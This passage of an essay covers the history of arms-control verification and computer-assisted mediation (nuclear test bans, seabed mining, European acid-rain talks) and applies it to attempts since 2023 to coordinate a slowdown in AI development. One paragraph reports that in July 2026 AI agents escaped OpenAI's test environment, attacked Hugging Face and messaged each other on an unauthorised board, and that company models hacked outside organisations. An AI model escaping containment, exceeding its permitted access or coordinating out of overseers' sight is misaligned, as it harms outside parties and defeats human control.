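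The Americans had other reasons for doubt. In December 1958, a month before Washington announced the new data, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reported misgivings in the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission about giving up tests, and noted how much planners wanted smaller and cleaner weapons. Alfred Gruenther, a retired American general, told the State Department in 1959 that many people thought the United States was using verification as a way out of the talks.

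Eisenhower doesn't fit this description, because he was willing to accept an imperfect system as long as it gave a reasonable level of deterrence. The most likely explanation is that the doubts were genuine, but that officials who wanted more tests had strong reasons to press them and little reason to look for the error in the Air Force's figures. If so, the doubts were not simply a cause or a pretext, since a technical doubt can be honest and still persist mainly because it is useful to someone.

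### Twenty inspections or three

In early 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a partial nuclear test ban. The United States proposed banning tests in the air and under water, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, or about 20 kilotons. The Soviets accepted, provided that smaller underground tests also stopped while both sides researched how to detect them. The leaders still had to settle how long this halt would last and how many inspections each country would allow. They were due to meet in Paris in May, but the chance of a deal was lost after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on May 1.

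After that, the two sides argued mainly about the number of inspections a year on Soviet territory:

| Period | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 8 to 10 in public, 5 in private | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | still preferred inspections | none |

Dean (1963) explained the American figure in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. Washington wanted one inspection for every five events that instruments couldn't identify. Soviet scientists had once estimated no more than 60 such events a year, which implied 12 inspections, while a figure of 100 implied 20. Dean's Soviet counterpart, Vasily Kuznetsov, refused to tie the number of inspections to the science.

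If five of the 60 unidentified events in a year were secret tests and inspectors picked sites at random, they would visit at least one test site 69% of the time with 12 inspections, 52% with eight, 36% with five and 23% with three. Good intelligence would improve these odds, but an inspector at the right place might still find nothing, because the evidence would be deep underground. Seismologists can calculate such percentages, but their science can't show which of them is high enough to deter a government or satisfy the US Senate.

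In public the two sides were at least five inspections apart, but Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle at five, two more than the Soviets had offered. His private limit is the kind of hidden information that Fearon writes about. Even a mediator who knew both limits could not have proposed a number that both sides would accept, because Khrushchev told the British ambassador in March 1963 that he would not add a single inspection. A mediator could have tried to trade inspections for something else, but Burr and Montford think that other problems would have prevented a comprehensive treaty anyway. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, opposed one and could probably have defeated it in the Senate.

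Better record-keeping might have prevented a quarrel over how many inspections a year the United States had said it would accept. In December 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he now accepted inspections, and that Dean had told Kuznetsov two to four a year would be enough. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. The Soviet claim rested on an October conversation of which no American record exists, though the interpreter, Alexander Akalovsky, backed Dean. Dean said he had deliberately avoided numbers until the Soviets accepted the principle of inspection, promising only that they would find the Americans reasonable. An agreed transcript would have settled who was right, but a negotiator who is being vague on purpose may not want one.

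Khrushchev objected more to the inspectors than to the number of inspections. He told the British ambassador that the scientists who wanted inspections were trying to bring spies into his country, and he later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Kennedy, who offered safeguards against spying, admitted that he didn't fully understand the difficulty. But Eisenhower's officials had valued inspection partly as a way to get observers into a closed society, so Khrushchev's suspicion was reasonable. Coe and Vaynman describe this tradeoff between proof and security.

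Both governments considered a partial remedy, sealed automatic seismic stations that they called "black boxes". Khrushchev offered three sites. Kennedy replied that none were in the main earthquake zones, where the boxes would be most useful for ruling out natural events, and Khrushchev agreed to move two of the sites. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, still refused to depend on the boxes because he didn't believe they could distinguish tests from earthquakes on their own. An AI inspector would meet the same objection in any area where nobody knows which measurement would reveal a breach, even though its confidentiality makes it easier for a government to let it in.

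### A treaty without underground tests

In July 1963 Khrushchev called for a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States had suggested this in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and he had rejected it each time. Negotiators in Moscow agreed on a text within days of starting work, and the American, British and Soviet governments signed it on 5 August. The treaty needed no inspectors because each country could monitor these tests from outside the others' territory.

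Political events, rather than a new scientific result, led the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on a partial test ban in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and hoped to isolate it. He had also warmly praised Kennedy's conciliatory June speech. Earlier analysis had shown which tests were easy to detect and which were not, so the leaders had a smaller deal ready when they wanted one. A similar fallback for AI might limit only the very large data centres that satellites can see, and leave smaller clusters and algorithm research alone.

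The Partial Test Ban Treaty did not cover underground tests, so the arms race continued through them, and they became routine. The Joint Chiefs had supported the treaty on conditions that included an aggressive programme of underground tests. These conditions suggest that solving the problem of telling tests from earthquakes might not have produced a comprehensive ban, because the military wanted to keep the underground testing that doubts about verification had protected. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. To win those votes, American negotiators had insisted on the "extraordinary events" exit clause, which Scher and colleagues reuse in their draft AI treaty.

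Analysts also advised Kennedy on whether a test ban was in America's interest. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, told him in 1962 that a comprehensive ban would probably favour the United States because it was ahead. The officials in charge refused to declassify the evidence for that lead. Publishing it might have reassured Congress, but it would also have given Moscow a reason to reject the ban. If an AI analyst found that a deal favoured its own government, that government could face the same problem.

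### Measuring the same bomb

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests at or below 150 kilotons, but neither ratified the treaty until 1990. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviets of probably exceeding the limit. Its evidence was seismic, and the uncertainty was again how to convert magnitude into yield. American formulas came largely from tests in Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the signal than the harder rock under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Under the 1959 American formula, a signal 0.3 magnitude units stronger doubles the estimated yield, so a legal 150-kiloton test could look like 300 kilotons. Many academic seismologists argued that, allowing for the geology, the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

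In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for American seismologists to set up instruments near Semipalatinsk. The Soviet Union had suspended nuclear testing at the time, so the seismologists could study how the local rock carried vibrations but had no explosions to measure. The arrangement was possible because Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader the year before, allowed the kind of foreign presence that Khrushchev had refused.

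The two governments still disagreed about whether seismic estimates were enough. The alternative was to measure the shock wave near the bomb, which required access to the test site. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* describes how scientists proposed that each country explode a bomb while teams from both countries measured it by both methods. The governments did this in 1988, which showed that seismic verification was effective. They then ratified the 1974 treaty and kept close-in measurement for certain cases.

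The article credits the ratification to a few scientists, which is probably too generous, since Gorbachev's policies and the end of the Cold War made agreement easier. But the joint experiment did remove a specific obstacle. The two sides had interpreted American data differently in 1959, whereas in 1988 they measured the same explosions with methods they had agreed on beforehand. Rivals who doubted an AI inspector could use a similar procedure, in which each side carries out a training run of known size and lets the other see whether the inspector reports it correctly.

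### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

Negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in 1994. Proving that a country has tested nothing is harder than proving that it stayed under 150 kilotons, but Burr and Montford report that by 2003 explosions above one kiloton were detectable in any environment with high probability. The Conference on Disarmament, where the talks were held, required consensus and failed to reach it in August 1996. The UN General Assembly then adopted the treaty by a vote on 10 September, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, a campaigning group of physicians.

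Monitoring under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has gone well. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a guide to the treaty by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that more than 90% of the 337 planned monitoring facilities are operating. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, says there have been fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine have not, including the United States, China and India, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

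Seismology has improved since Kennedy's time, but not enough to bring these states into the treaty. Opponents in the United States still cited verification. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush argued that nobody could verify or enforce the treaty. Some yields will always be too small to detect, so opponents can keep raising this objection however much the instruments improve. A version of it returned in late 2025, when President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny, and the United States and Russia threatened to resume their own.

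The monitoring network may still be helping to deter nuclear tests. Nearly all testing stopped without a binding treaty, and a government that tests at any militarily useful size must expect the world to know within hours. If the network does deter tests, that would be a reason for AI developers and governments to build monitoring before they agree on what to limit, as Carlsmith's idea of "building the brakes" implies. But it's hard to tell how much of the restraint comes from monitoring and how much from the established nuclear powers having already tested plenty of weapons.

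### Missile defence and biological weapons

The talks that led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 depended on an argument rather than a measurement. American analysts had concluded that missile defences would make both sides less safe, because each would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Soviet leaders found this strange. US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967. By McNamara's account, Kosygin answered that defence was moral and attack was not. American scientists had already been making the same case to Soviet colleagues for several years, partly at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met unofficially. In the 1972 treaty, both governments agreed to limit missile defences to two sites each.

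The political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits the Soviet scientists who took up the argument that a race in missile defences was pointless and carried it to their leaders. Another explanation is that the Soviets' own defences worked poorly and the Senate's narrow approval of an American system in 1969 gave Moscow a practical reason to bargain. Both can be true, since a leader who fears losing such a race will listen more carefully to someone who says it is pointless. The case is encouraging for AI advisers, but Soviet leaders already knew the Soviet experts who brought them the argument, and an American-built adviser would not have that advantage in Beijing.

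The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, had no system for checking compliance. Between 1995 and 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

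In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, objecting that it would expose trade secrets and fail to catch cheats. Critics called these objections a pretext, because the Bush administration disliked binding arms control and the United States was running secret biodefence projects that inspectors might have questioned. But verification was also hard. The equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and government experts who reviewed possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993 thought that none would be sufficient by itself. AI development is closer to this case than to nuclear testing, since the same chips can run permitted and forbidden work and an inspector would have to see a company's most valuable secrets. An inspector that kept those secrets confidential could have answered the first objection in 2001. To answer the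 second, it would also have needed a reliable way to tell research on a weapon from research on a defence against it, which no government had.

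## Computer models and AI in real negotiations

No number of inspections would have suited both Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963, but a mediator could have looked for something to trade for inspections. Computers are good at this kind of search. Suppose governments A and B are discussing a pause in AI development and easier exports of AI chips, and each scores the possible deals relative to having no deal.

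| Deal | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause alone | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Easier exports alone | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 | +4 |

B would reject the pause on its own and A would reject the exports on their own, but both would accept the package. Negotiators who tried to settle one issue at a time would fail on both and might wrongly conclude that no agreement was possible.

Now suppose B thinks a pause would be a disaster and scores it at −5. The package gives A +2 and B −2, so the total is 0. A would have to hand over its whole gain just to bring B back to where it started. Exports alone would still create a joint gain of 2 if B gave A something in return, such as access to minerals. A program that searched only for deals both governments liked would drop the pause and suggest a trade agreement.

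Ten yes-or-no issues allow 1,024 possible packages, and thirty allow more than a billion, so a computer could find combinations that people would miss. But the computer needs data on how each government values every issue, and these values can depend on the rest of the package. If B could use the imported chips to break out of the pause, A might score the exports at −4 whenever the package also included a pause. A's total would then be −1, and it would refuse a package that looked good when somebody added up the separate scores.

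### The price of minerals on the seabed

In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that the resources of the seabed beyond national limits were "the common heritage of mankind". Some people then believed that the metal there was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Much of it was in nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea had to decide what mining companies would pay an international authority for the right to collect them. Nobody had ever mined the deep sea commercially, so the delegates were arguing about hypothetical profits.

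In 1978 a group at MIT led by J. D. Nyhart published a computer model of what a deep-seabed mine would cost. Users could enter proposed payments and see what return a mining company would earn. Roger Fisher and William Ury tell the best-known story about it in their negotiation guide *Getting to Yes* (1981). India, speaking for developing countries, wanted companies to pay $60 million per site before mining began, while the United States wanted no initial fee. The model indicated that paying that much five years before the mine earned anything would make mining practically impossible, and the Indian delegate agreed to reconsider. It also indicated that companies could afford some initial fee, and the Americans, who had got most of their information from the mining companies, changed their position too.

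The timing of payments mattered because the two sides valued early money differently. A company that needs a 15% annual return would rather pay $120 million when mining starts than $60 million five years earlier. A poor country that could borrow at 5% would rather receive anything above about $77 million when mining starts than the earlier $60 million. Leaving aside the risk that the mine never opens, a payment of $100 million at the start of mining would suit both better. The 1982 convention moved in this direction by charging companies $1 million a year until production began, then letting them choose between a royalty and a smaller royalty combined with a share of profits.

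Profit sharing also lets two sides reach a deal when they disagree about future profits. Suppose a mine will earn either $200 million a year or $20 million. The companies think there is a 30% chance of the higher figure, and the developing countries think the chance is 70%. If the companies hand over half the profits, they expect to pay $37 million a year and the countries expect to receive $73 million. Both would prefer this to a fixed fee of $40 million a year.

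The same approach could work for a slowdown. Suppose Washington would lose 10 from a halt and Beijing would gain 10, and the two governments agree to stop only if certain tests reveal a dangerous capability. Washington thinks there is a 10% chance of that, and Beijing thinks 50%. Washington's expected loss from the promise is then 1 and Beijing's expected gain is 5, so there is room for a trade. A government that believes AI is safe can get something in return for a promise it doesn't expect to have to keep. But if the tests did reveal danger, Washington would lose the full 10 and have a strong reason to dispute the result.

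### Why delegates accepted the model, and why Washington still refused

*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) examines four negotiations in which analytic models played a part. It concludes that a model can do some of a mediator's work when it appears independent and credible. The model can help negotiators find joint gains and let them abandon an entrenched position without seeming to concede to an opponent. This matches the Indian delegate's change of mind, since he could say he was responding to the economics of mining, not to American pressure. The MIT model came from a university, and its developers had published it, so other delegations could examine its assumptions.

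The model was still American, and Sebenius had worked for the American side in the talks. *The Elements of Negotiation Management* (Nyhart and Samarasan, 1987) claims that it helped to bring consensus, but Nyhart had led the project. The Indian and American delegates seem to have changed their positions after seeing the results, which is better evidence than a general claim of influence. But we can't know what would have happened without the model, and delegates who had already decided to compromise might have welcomed it as an excuse.

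The model also didn't get the United States into the treaty. In January 1982 President Reagan said most of the draft was acceptable but major elements of the seabed mining rules were not (Reagan Library, 1982). The conference adopted the convention in April by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, and in July Reagan said the United States would not sign. He argued that the mining rules would deter development, force companies to share technology, and give the United States too little say in the authority's decisions. A cost model can help show whether a rule would deter mining, but it can't settle how many votes a rich country should have.

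France and Japan, which could also mine the seabed, voted for the convention. Their governments had the same economic analysis available, so they probably differed from the United States in what they wanted. Sebenius had already warned that a model's kind of rationality may be irrelevant when negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash. The model had helped settle terms with the previous American administration, but Reagan's, which took office the year before the vote, was much more hostile to international control of mining.

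In 1994 governments rewrote the mining rules to meet American and other objections, and dropped the payment formula they had carefully negotiated. The International Seabed Authority (2022), which the convention created, lists the principles that replaced the formula, including that payments should be fair, simple and similar to those for mining on land. President Clinton's administration chose to follow the treaty's terms, as David and Digeser recount in *The United States and the Law of the Sea Treaty*, but the United States has never ratified the treaty.

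The Authority therefore had to work out the payments again. In 2019 its members were comparing four models, from the African Group, a Chinese university, the German economics ministry and MIT, according to DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019). They had far more analysis than the delegates of the 1970s. But Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reports that the rules for commercial mining were still under negotiation in March 2026. Some countries want mining to start soon and others want to delay it, and better estimates of a mine's profits are unlikely to end that disagreement.

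### Cutting sulphur where it does the most harm

European governments relied on a computer model much more heavily when they negotiated over acid rain. Power stations and factories released sulphur dioxide, and the prevailing wind carried much of it towards northern Europe, where soils and lakes were especially sensitive to acid. In 1985 governments agreed that each would cut its emissions by 30%. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they reached this agreement without an integrated model. For the next agreement, negotiators planned another uniform cut, this time of 60%.

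*How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) explains how the Regional Acidification Information and Simulation model, or RAINS, changed this plan. Hordijk and Amann both led work on the model at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. RAINS estimates how much pollution each country's economy produces, what it would cost to remove, where the wind carries it, and how much damage it does there. Users can set an environmental goal and get the cheapest way to reach it, usually within minutes.

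A simple example shows why a uniform cut is wasteful. Two countries each emit 100 units of sulphur, and removing a unit costs €1 million. Half of the first country's sulphur falls on sensitive lakes, but only a tenth of the second country's does. If both cut by 60%, they spend €120 million and keep 36 units out of the lakes. If the first country cuts 72 units and the second cuts nothing, they protect the lakes equally well for €72 million. The first country pays €12 million more than under the uniform cut and the second country saves €60 million, so the second could compensate the first and still save money.

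Negotiators were slow to accept unequal cuts, partly because a uniform cut looks fair and unequal ones can distort competition. They gradually agreed to base the talks on "critical loads", the amount of acid that an ecosystem can absorb each year without long-term damage. In 1992 they asked the institute to analyse a range of scenarios. In one, only 7% of ecosystems would receive more sulphur than their critical load, compared with 30% in 1990. Hordijk and Amann report that this scenario, with minor changes, became the basis of the protocol that European governments signed in Oslo in 1994. They estimate the saving over the uniform cut at several billion euros a year.

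Under the protocol, Germany promised to cut its emissions by 83% from their 1980 level by 2000, while Spain promised only 35%. Britain promised 50% by 2000 and had until 2010 to reach 80%. These staggered dates suggest that governments treated the model's results as a starting point for bargaining over what they could manage.

Governments had several reasons to trust RAINS. The researchers came from many countries, and scientific organisations from both sides of the Iron Curtain funded the institute. National experts checked their own countries' data in bilateral sessions with the modellers. The institute also let governments run the model themselves and trained their officials to use it. It had begun building RAINS in 1983, nine years before negotiators asked for the decisive scenarios.

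An AI mediator for a slowdown in AI development would probably have nine months at most. It would also be much harder to examine than RAINS, because officials could trace a RAINS result back to a cost estimate or a wind pattern, and nobody can do that with a neural network. The AI could instead build an ordinary model like RAINS for experts from both countries to check, so they would need to trust the AI much less. But that model would still need measurements. Chemists could measure how much acid damages a lake, but there is no comparable way to measure how much a given training run adds to the risk of losing control of AI.

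Negotiators in the sulphur talks had a plan before they used the RAINS model and changed that plan afterwards, which allows a rough comparison. This is fairly good evidence that RAINS led to a more efficient agreement. It's much weaker evidence that there would have been no agreement without it, because governments had already agreed on one protocol and were heading for another. Sulphur emissions in Europe fell by more than 60% over two decades, but changes in fuel and technology explain part of the fall, and many of the dirtiest factories in eastern Europe closed after communism ended. Hordijk and Amann also have an interest in the model's reputation.

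### Models that negotiators ignored

The well-known cases are a biased sample, because people write about models that seem to have worked. Nyhart and Samarasan describe a case in which negotiators did not use the available models when discussing a plan to monitor oil and gas exploration on Georges Bank, a fishing ground off New England. Two MIT students interviewed participants and found that both scientists and negotiators had doubted the models' data and hidden assumptions. The models of the time were also underdeveloped for this kind of negotiation.

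Samarasan (1990), in *Negotiation as Discovery and Design*, argues that a model is useful only if all the parties accept its use and understand it at some level. They should also feel that the process belongs to them. If each side brings its own model instead, they fight what other researchers had called "the battle of the printout". Samarasan adds that technical experts are no better than policymakers at ignoring their own interests, so leaving the modelling to them only makes it look objective. The seismologists in 1959, for example, did not set their own interests aside.

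Nyhart's group at MIT also wrote ONDINE, a program that looks very much like an early AI mediator. Two negotiators confidentially entered how they valued each issue and what terms they would refuse. If no deal was acceptable to both, the program prompted them for new information. Otherwise it worked out the deals that neither side could improve on without hurting the other. It could show them these deals, or only indicate that a better deal than theirs existed and let them keep talking.

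David Lax, a negotiation scholar, predicted that people would stop bargaining and instead try to work out what to feed the program to get a larger share. This is a practical version of the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved. Nyhart and Samarasan replied that such a program could still help in very complicated talks, or after the parties had reached a basic agreement and wanted to improve it. The neutral mediator that Forethought sketched in 2026 has much the same structure, with AI delegates supplying the information. Language models would make such a system easier to use, because a diplomat could explain a position in words instead of numbers, but they wouldn't give the diplomat any more reason to be honest.

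Samarasan found that by 1990 no widely adopted method of resolving disputes used computers in this way. He argued that existing methods are based on the assumption that the parties are more or less adversaries, while building a model together requires them to trust each other and share information. Lawyers and mediators also knew little about computers and could see them as a threat to their role, and people thought a computer would interfere with the timing of a negotiation. Foreign ministries could have the same reservations about AI, however capable it becomes.

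### Language models in diplomacy today

The United Nations has used AI to consult people outside the negotiating room. In June 2020 the office of its envoy for Yemen held an online consultation with more than 500 Yemenis about a ceasefire and the peace process. Later that year the UN mission in Libya held several, each with about 1,000 Libyans. Participants typed answers in their own words and voted on a sample of other people's answers, and the software estimated how widely the whole group would support each one. The software was older and simpler than today's chatbots, but it let a mediator learn within hours what hundreds of people thought.

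These consultations measured the share of participants who supported each statement, but not how much the consultations influenced the talks. Yemen's warring parties didn't agree on a nationwide truce until April 2022, almost two years later, and the people who joined an online discussion had little power over the commanders who could break a truce. Similar software might show two governments that their citizens would support an AI slowdown, but it wouldn't reveal the terms that either government would privately accept.

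Foreign ministries have mostly adopted language models for office work. The US State Department, for example, introduced a chatbot called StateChat in 2024, which its staff use to draft, translate and summarise documents. This may free some diplomats to think harder about negotiations, but it is far from having a model estimate how far Beijing would compromise or propose the terms of a treaty.

The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has used Pentagon funding to work on language models for questions of war and peace. In one project, the lab gave a model hundreds of past peace agreements and news reports of what Russia and Ukraine were demanding, then used it to look for terms both might accept. Advocates of using AI in negotiations have this kind of search for package deals in mind, but the lab had to rely on what the two governments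 said in public. Governments may bluff in public, so the model might rule out deals their leaders would accept or suggest deals they only pretend to want.

Plans for automated negotiation between governments, including Forethought's, go beyond these examples. Even if a foreign ministry used AI to prepare for talks that succeeded, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the AI had helped. The ministry would probably keep its use of AI secret, and nobody could see how the same talks would have gone without it. Laboratory experiments can compare talks with and without AI, but their volunteers have much less at stake.

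Forethought suggests testing AI arbitrators by giving an AI all the evidence in a real dispute and letting it reach its own decision, while human arbitrators make the actual one. Governments could similarly have an AI write proposals during a negotiation and keep them sealed until the talks were over. The negotiators could then say whether any proposal was better than the deal they had signed, or would have rescued talks that failed. They would be judging with hindsight, and some would not want to admit that a program had found what they missed. Both governments would also have to let the AI read their confidential instructions, so the test would be much easier to try in a trade dispute between allies than in talks between Washington and Beijing.

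## Attempts to coordinate on AI since 2023, and the sceptics' case about incentives

Nobody has tested whether an AI could have found a deal that negotiators missed in talks about AI. But governments and companies have been trying to coordinate on AI since 2023, and where they got stuck gives some idea of whether better thinking would have helped.

The sceptics think help from AI would not have made much difference. In their view, the parties already know what a slowdown would involve, since Scher and colleagues have drafted an entire treaty. The parties decline to slow down because they expect to gain from racing, because they don't trust each other, or because voters and investors would punish them for stopping. An AI that finds better terms or writes clearer memos would not change any of these reasons.

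The writer Dror Poleg illustrates the point with traffic. If every car drove itself perfectly but took the fastest route for its own passenger, the roads would still jam. A system that made some cars wait for others might clear the jams, but people would have to accept it, and somebody would have to decide whose journey takes longer. He concludes that AI may make intelligence abundant while consensus stays scarce. Adam Elkus, in The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, adds that intelligence depends on the information people choose to provide. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, informants, spies and senior officers each told their superiors what they wanted to hear, so Vladimir Putin planned the war using false information. An AI analyst working for Washington or Beijing would rely on the same kind of officials.

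People who apply this argument to AI governance mostly talk about motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, say the big AI companies' request for permission to coordinate is a ruse. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, said of his government's position in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

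Bessent's remark gives the sceptics less support than it seems to. He was describing distrust, which an inspector might reduce and which would be the only obstacle to cooperation in a stag hunt. But a government that simply wanted to win would say the same thing.

If the sceptics are right, the parties should sign only agreements that don't require them to give anything up, however good the analysis. If they are wrong, some attempts should have failed because the parties lacked something AI could supply, such as facts about the danger, terms that everybody could accept, or proof of compliance. Outsiders see only what the parties say in public, so deciding which was missing is a matter of judgement.

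### Summits and pledges

In November 2023, the United States, China and more than two dozen other governments met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including one from China, promised not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's joint statement, and Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry.

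The evidence that AI could be dangerous did not weaken between the Bletchley and Paris summits, but the United States elected a new president. This supports the sceptics' case, although the summit texts asked for so little that signing or refusing them is weak evidence of how a government would treat a real limit.

Anthropic had made a firmer pledge, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped it in February 2026. Semafor, a news site, reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

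A company that would pause when far ahead but not when level with its rivals is worried about being overtaken. Proof that those rivals had stopped too would address this worry, so the obstacle may have been a lack of such proof, and an inspector could in principle provide it. A sceptic would answer that Anthropic gave up its promise when keeping it required a sacrifice. Both readings fit what happened, because a company can sincerely want everybody to stop and still be unwilling to stop alone.

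### From the July letter to the White House accord

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that month that their models had hacked outside organisations. Both companies paused some training, then largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards.

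More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies also signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They admitted that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, but as the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out, it didn't define a method of pacing. The letter clearly lacked specific terms, though employees can't commit their companies to any.

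Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supplied some terms in an essay on 12 September. He proposed three steps:

- Independent evaluators, from organisations such as the nonprofit METR, would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- The companies would coordinate on the pace of development.
- Governments would cooperate globally.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day, according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman pledged to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

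Admitting evaluators was the only step that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take immediately. The sceptics would have predicted this, because a company can admit evaluators without anyone else's consent and gives up less by doing so than by slowing down. Still, evaluators working inside two rival companies could learn whether both had slowed down, and so provide the proof that a joint slowdown needs.

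Competitors suspected the companies' motives. The French company Mistral said some incumbents were pushing for regulation that would favour them. Chinese state media called the proposal a response to Chinese competition, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* notes that Amodei had written of slowing China's progress and widening the American lead. Beijing had little reason to see that as an offer of mutual restraint, since a proposal has a chance of interesting both countries only if it slows both.

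On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI (also called SpaceXAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Under it, each company should monitor its models' capabilities, give an internal team the power to verify this, accept an external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the process. The accord has 308 words and no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter. *Incumbent Advantage* also says every leading developer already had such controls and the companies had publicly demanded more than they signed.

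AI Central believes that the companies want rules that only large incumbents can afford to follow, and points to a line in the accord about turning its measures into law. But companies with that aim would presumably have preferred a binding law to a voluntary accord, so the accord's weakness suggests that the government was the reluctant party. Earlier in the month, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". Some companies may also have felt free to demand strict rules because they expected him to refuse.

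### Competition law

Amodei's second step raises an antitrust problem. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down on its own, but rivals who agree to slow down together are agreeing to give customers less, which a court might treat like an agreement to raise prices.

Six days after Amodei published his essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers. They claim that the companies had already agreed to slow down, and that this could make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that AI development should slow for safety's sake, but their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving safety to private agreements between powerful companies. The two sides therefore agree about the danger but disagree about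 who should decide, and Poleg expects intelligence to leave this kind of dispute unsolved.

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" and suspects the companies of wanting rules that keep newcomers out. Lina Khan, his predecessor, and Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also think existing law is enough. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited companies with concrete worries to come and talk.

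Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains what antitrust law already allows. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signatures of malicious software. That would cover much of what AI companies need to tell each other about rogue agents. The 2014 statement doesn't settle whether they may coordinate their pace of development, the capabilities of their models or their release dates, as a slowdown would require.

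In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed it but wanted official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. In that case, the Court rejected an engineering society's defence that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap bids led to unsafe buildings.

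Several experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. An AI lawyer could help the companies define a narrow arrangement and get an answer faster. But these letters only describe the department's own intentions, so subscribers could still sue.

Competition law would make it particularly awkward for an AI to mediate between companies. To propose a joint schedule, the AI would need to know each company's release plans and the capabilities of its unreleased models, which competition lawyers tell rivals never to share. Even if it kept this information secret, the result could be unlawful, because the companies would end up agreeing on how fast to go. The simplest solution is for a government to order all of them to slow down, since companies obeying a regulator haven't made an agreement with each other.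 But that depends on whether the government wants a slowdown.

Antitrust law is a real obstacle to companies agreeing on a pace of AI development, but a poor excuse for not cooperating in more limited ways. Altman said that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting, and Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* finds more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate suggests.

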